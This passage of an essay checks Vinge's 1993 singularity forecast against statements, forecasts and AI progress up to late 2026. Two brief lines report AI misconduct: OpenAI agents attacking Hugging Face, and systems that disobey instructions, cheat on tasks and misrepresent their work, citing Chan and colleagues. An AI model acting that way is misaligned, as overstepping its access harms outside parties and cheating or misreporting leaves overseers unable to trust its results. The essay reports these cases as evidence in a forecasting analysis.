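Every exponential looks like that from every point, as the doubling example showed. Altman's essay describes a world without a singularity in Vinge's sense, because forecasters can extend a smooth curve and no existing model has to fail. He expected the 2030s to be wildly different in some respects, but thought people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. This view is much closer to Kurzweil's accelerating change, or to what More called a surge.

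The event horizon is an odd image for a public announcement. An astronaut falling into a sufficiently large black hole would notice nothing as she crossed the horizon, and no measurement she made there could tell her that she had. That suits Altman's remark that the change so far was less weird than it should be, but it also means that nobody could check his claim by looking around. The image's only definite implication is that there is no way back, yet OpenAI's decision to pause training of its most capable models in September 2026 shows that at least one company could still stop for a time.

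Fortune (2025) took Altman's singularity to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported that people had argued fiercely about it on social media. Altman's essay is more cautious. He distinguishes using AI to speed up AI research from a system rewriting its own code without human help, and calls the former a "larval version" of self-improvement. He also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, which the mathematical proofs of that year arguably fulfil. He thought 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. He could have made both predictions without mentioning a singularity.

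#### From approaching to arrived

A year later, Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He called it the moment that he and others used to discuss at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way". The episode came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 31 July Elon Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, wrote that AI had surpassed people in many ways and that we were in the singularity, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026). The same article says that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had described AI in May as an early form of the singularity.

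Journalists defined "singularity" in different ways. ABC News called it a threshold at which AI can improve itself, leading to rapid progress that may be hard to control. The Chinese article credited the idea to Kurzweil in 2005 and defined it as AI improving itself faster than people can monitor and control. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) described AI far surpassing human abilities and speeding up technology. None of these definitions includes the failure of existing models of the future, which was Vinge's reason for choosing the word.

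How far the evidence supports the leaders depends on how they define the singularity, and a claim that leaves the term undefined is hard to prove wrong. If the singularity begins when AI contributes to its own improvement, Altman had a reasonable case in July 2026, since companies were already using AI for part of their research. If it requires self-sustaining acceleration, nobody had shown that this had started. If it requires a mind that far surpasses the best people at nearly all intellectual work, it hadn't arrived on the evidence so far.

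Musk was more definite in November. After Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*, 2026). El Cronista noted that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence in the post.

LeCun objected that no car can yet drive everywhere without human help, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Other users replied that a 17-year-old also has 17 years of experience, and that driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers.

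LeCun's examples show that AI hasn't surpassed people at everything. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, which most writers define in terms of intellectual work, because both involve moving about in the physical world. Musk's inference has a similar fault, since one extraordinary proof shows great ability in mathematics but not in law, politics or running a company.

The proof fits Vinge's mild claim about understanding much better than it fits Musk's announcement. It has about 17.4 million lines of Lean code and would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language, according to Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026). Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered all of it, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that nobody yet knew why the theorem was true.

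## Vinge's dated forecast compared with events to 2026

In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. In the text, he said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He added those years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Fixed years keep the deadline from moving later each time someone repeats the forecast.

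It is hard to say whether the means existed in 2023, since nobody knows exactly what they are. The window from 2005 to 2030 is a better test, and Vinge didn't move it. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, he wrote that the range was still reasonable. In a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) said friends kept asking whether the singularity was on schedule, and he stood by the same dates. Good had wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2001.

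Vinge did not say what probability he meant by "surprised". If he meant that the event had less than a 10% chance of coming before the window and less than a 10% chance of coming after it, he gave the window more than an 80% chance. A miss would then count against his judgment, but it would not prove that the forecast was foolish.

### From computer hardware to a date

Vinge projected the steady improvement of computers forward until they matched the human brain, but nobody knew how long that would take. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, which made supercomputers, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. According to Vinge, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons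 compute far more than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

These views imply very different dates. If computers double in power every 18 months, they would reach a 1,000-fold increase around 2007, after about ten doublings, and a ten-billion-fold increase around 2042, after about 33. Vinge's window fits just inside the majority's range of 2002 to 2032.

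Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, so he thought the machines would probably need hardware considerably more powerful than a brain. He didn't claim that a computer would start thinking just because it was powerful enough. The earliest that superhuman AI could arrive was therefore roughly when hardware matched the brain, and he was guessing how long the software would take.

The fastest computer of June 1993, a Thinking Machines model, did about 60 billion calculations a second. Supercomputers passed 1,000 times that speed in late 2004. El Capitan, which became the fastest in November 2024, does about 1.7 billion billion. A minority thought neurons do much more than others assumed, and by their estimate El Capitan is still more than 300 times slower than a brain. Nobody has settled which group was right, but the question matters less now that AI systems write software and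 prove theorems without anyone knowing how their hardware compares with a brain. Vinge was right to watch hardware, because neural networks turned out to need enormous amounts of calculation, but he probably did not need to compare it with the brain.

In a 2005 talk to the USENIX computing conference, Vinge advised the audience not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", although he had used the method himself. He told them to prepare several scenarios instead, and described four. Three depended on whether computer hardware collapsed, levelled off, or kept improving long enough to produce the singularity. A collapse might happen if something disabled all the semiconductors on which civilisation had come to depend. In the fourth scenario, governments used computers to enforce the law everywhere. He told people to watch for symptoms of each.

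### The symptoms

A symptom is evidence of a coming singularity only if it is more likely when one is coming than when one isn't. The table gives grades for five symptoms that Vinge named between 1993 and 2005.

| Symptom | What it would suggest | Grade in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation takes over higher and higher jobs | Singularity | Partly seen |
| Radical ideas spread ever faster | Singularity | Untestable as stated |
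| Computer hardware stops improving | No singularity | Not seen |
| Programmers use unpredictable, "biological" methods for large systems | Singularity | Seen |
| The arrival surprises the researchers themselves | Singularity | Untestable until it happens |

In 1993 Vinge could point to programs that did algebra or technical drawing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the automation of much more skilled work, with staff at leading AI companies now delegating core research tasks to teams of AI systems. But Vinge also expected true technological unemployment, and employment studies so far show at most a problem for young workers in jobs exposed to AI. The automation of more skilled work is also weak evidence that superhuman AI is approaching, because machines have been taking over such work for two centuries and would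 probably have continued to do so for a while even if superhuman AI were impossible.

The claim about ideas is harder to grade because Vinge gave no measure. He felt that ideas that once took decades to enter the culture were taking about eighteen months, but admitted that he might be losing his imagination with age. Surveys suggest that the public is slow to change its mind about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), people rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale whose highest score, 10, represents an effect as large as the rise of humans. Over nine months the public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, while the average for superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, rose from 7.50 to 7.89. A radical idea can apparently spread quickly among people who follow a subject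 but hardly at all among everyone else.

Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s if he was wrong about the singularity. The speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 13 months from 1993 to 2008 and about every 18 months from then until 2024, so growth slowed but did not level off. Individual processors almost stopped getting faster around 2005, and engineers responded by using more of them at once, which also suits neural networks.

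Vinge was most clearly right about one symptom, the change in programming. In 2005 he suggested that programming might come to resemble evolution, embryology, teaching or sociology. Developers now train their most capable systems, which is closest to teaching. He thought this would happen with what he called "Mongo Projects", very large projects with vague specifications whose customers were still sure they would recognise success. That is a fair description of a general AI assistant. Current systems are also unpredictable, as he expected. Chan and colleagues report that these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

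Software engineering hasn't ended, however, because most of what these systems write is ordinary step-by-step code. The change of method is still the most informative symptom, since Vinge expected it only if the singularity was coming. But the evidence is limited because trained systems could also level off at a useful but merely human standard.

Vinge expected superintelligence to come as a surprise, and imagined researchers protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting a few parameters. AI has instead improved visibly for years. Forecasters have misjudged its speed, but that is different from not seeing it coming. If superintelligence arrives after this much warning, this part of his forecast will have been wrong.

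### The future without a singularity

Vinge took seriously the possibility that no one would manage to write the necessary software. In his 1998 ranking, which Finney and colleagues preserve, it came second, behind only a very hard takeoff from finely distributed systems. In 2003 he called it the strongest argument against the singularity and said his original essay had missed it.

Vinge ranked four outcomes by name, and a conventional AI project was not among them. By 2010 he called his favourite route "Digital Gaia", in which networked sensors and processors fill everyday objects. The most capable systems of 2026 run in a few enormous data centres, which is nearly the opposite. If his date turns out to be right, the superintelligent machine will probably have come from a conventional AI project, a route he ranked below failure.

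Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described in detail how the singularity could fail to happen. In an "Age of Failed Dreams", companies would attempt ever larger software projects to exploit their powerful computers, and some would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Vinge observed that human flight controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point. After enough disasters, buyers would stop wanting faster computers that nobody could use properly. Manufacturers would then slow down, even without reaching a physical limit, and so would research that needed better computers. People would be left with very good entertainment and huge databases, and in 2040 nerds in old people's homes would wander around asking where the singularity was.

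This explanation is more convincing than a prediction that Moore's law will end, because it gives a reason for hardware to stall while physics still allows progress. So far the loop has run in the other direction. AI became useful, and demand for computers rose so much that Chan and colleagues put AI companies' spending, as a share of the American economy, above that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But investors could still withdraw if the systems disappointed them, so the Age of Failed Dreams remains possible, though it would start from a much higher level than Vinge imagined.

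Vinge didn't think people would be safe without a singularity. His talk described three long-run possibilities: a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, a golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the wheel much more plausible than the golden age. His main remedy was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would make extinction less likely and give people many histories to learn from, much as doctors learn more from thousands of patients than from one.

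### What forecasters were predicting in 2026

Few recent forecasts are about the same event as Vinge's. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines predictions from anyone who registers. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. It published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in August and revised its forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published their paper in September.

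| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Expert panel | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median of October 2032 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI automates months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations |
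| AI Futures, November 2026 | A company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than its AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The expert date is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is somewhere in the late 2050s, later than the conditional date. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

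The forecasts differ partly because their definitions do. An AI that can replace AI researchers might still be a poor lawyer. The Metaculus question requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, which Vinge's machine wouldn't need to do. Even within AI research there is no agreed measure, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which separates the share of research tasks an AI can do from how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. A company could make its AI run on a tenth of the computing power without enabling it to do any new tasks.

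Definitions can't fully explain the difference between the two forecasts. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 and its successors then improve rapidly, they should master most other intellectual work long before 2050. The expert panel and AI Futures can both be right only if that later improvement is slow. People disagree a good deal about this. Some expected faster AI research to transform the economy and others doubted that the effects would be so dramatic, so METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI research accelerated.

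#### How much a trend depends on its starting point

The AI Futures Project extrapolates, as Vinge did, but from AI's effects on programming more than from hardware. Its preferred measure is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In August, one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated the current uplift at 2. He assumed that the gain, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would mean AI could replace a company's programmers entirely. With a current uplift of u, the wait in months is

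5 × log2(19 / (u − 1)).

For u = 2 this gives about 21 months, or spring 2028, but nobody knows u very well. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected to benefit most were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would give spring 2029, and 1.04 would give spring 2030. All of these dates fall within Vinge's window, but they concern programming and assume that the trend continues.

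The November revision shows how sensitive such forecasts are to new evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Kokotajlo, the boldest of the group, had given even odds that AI would replace AI researchers before 2029. In the revision, every member thought this likely in 2027. On this one measure, Lifland and colleagues put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August the project had judged that, across many measures, progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

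Others revised their forecasts too. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). He called for a pause in some of the work that makes AI more capable. The same article notes that METR's estimate covers tasks with clearly gradable answers and that some of the data behind it couldn't be published. So several prominent forecasts now depend on one estimate that outsiders can't fully check. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts were a move in the right direction, but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

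### The record of the forecasters

Expert panels have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 4% a year. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. The experts clearly didn't expect this so soon, although one early success doesn't refute a probability.

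The experts also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the horizon for 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. As the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The experts expected 8 hours by 2030, which is less than one and a half doublings from the May measurement. Even if each doubling took seven months, METR's average for 2019 to 2025, AI would reach 8 hours in early 2027.

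In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts had also been too slow. He suggested that when a company leader promised something in six months, it would have been sensible to expect it in six to eighteen.

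This is good evidence against relying on the panel's date of 2050, but much weaker evidence for the leaders' dates, because people who always predict rapid progress will look best whenever progress is rapid. Eighteen months is also too short to show whether the leaders would notice a slowdown. The easiest measures to score are benchmarks, and AI improves faster on those than at most paid work.

### Reasons it might take longer

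Chan and colleagues think AI may overcome four sources of friction, but these give a sceptic better material than LeCun's examples of driving and robots:

- Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas.
- Experiments need computing power and data, and both are limited.
- Some tasks may resist automation and hold up everything else.
- Some steps take a fixed amount of time, such as training runs that last three months or more.

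They have some evidence on the first. Economists and AI researchers use r for the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, fully automated research would speed up even as it got harder, which corresponds to f below 2 in the doubling sum. Earlier work on three areas of AI research gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But the uncertainty is large, and the estimates don't cover r after the easier discoveries are gone.

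If each new generation of AI needed a three-month training run, and the runs had to happen one after another, companies could fit in only about 16 more by the end of 2030. That might still be enough, and developers can also improve a model after training without starting again. Data may be a tighter limit. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028, so AI will have to learn more from its own attempts. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but a biology experiment takes time and may give an unclear result.

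The best argument for a later date is therefore that AI could be superhuman at mathematics for years before it is superhuman at everything else. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, disagrees, arguing in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) that AI no longer lacks raw intelligence, only context, know-how and specialised knowledge. But those are a large part of what makes someone good at running a hospital or winning a lawsuit, and much of that knowledge isn't written down where an AI can learn it.

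### Judging the forecast at the end of 2030

Vinge set a demanding standard in his later talks, where the singularity required creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". His 1993 phrase, "greater than human intelligence", didn't specify how many dimensions this had to cover. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that superintelligence still has no agreed technical threshold. Anyone judging Vinge's forecast would therefore have to choose one before knowing the result.

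A reasonable test would cover twenty fields, including law, history, engineering, fiction and mathematics. In each, an AI and a team of the best specialists would spend several months on new problems, and judges would compare the work without knowing who had produced it. The forecast would have succeeded if the AI won in nearly all the fields by 31 December 2030, and failed if it lost in many, even if it excelled at mathematics.

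Damien Sullivan argued in 1998 that companies already achieved superhuman things, so in that sense the singularity had happened long ago. Vinge's list of routes to superhuman intelligence included networks of people and computers, so without a rule such as using teams as the opponents, almost any large organisation could make his forecast true.

The result might still be unclear. Vinge allowed in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* that people might disagree about exactly when the transition began and ended in a soft takeoff. An AI that won in twelve of the twenty fields in 2030 would fail the test, but a historian might later decide that the transition had been well under way by then.

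Vinge's forecast could also fail for different reasons. If AI stopped improving, he would have been wrong about the technology. If governments or companies deliberately held it back, he would have been wrong in his more confident claim that nobody could prevent the singularity, even if every government feared it. Unlike Vinge, AI Futures makes its forecasts on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development, so a deliberate slowdown would not prove them wrong.

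Vinge's date and his claim that the future after the singularity is unpredictable need separate tests. In 2010 he treated them as separate questions. He thought people had learned nothing more about the world after the singularity, but might have learned more about the approach to it. A correct date would show that people could forecast the approach from trends in computing, but wouldn't confirm that the future afterwards is unpredictable. If superintelligence arrived in 2029 and people's earlier forecasts for 2035 proved accurate, Vinge would have been right about the date but wrong that nobody could predict what followed.
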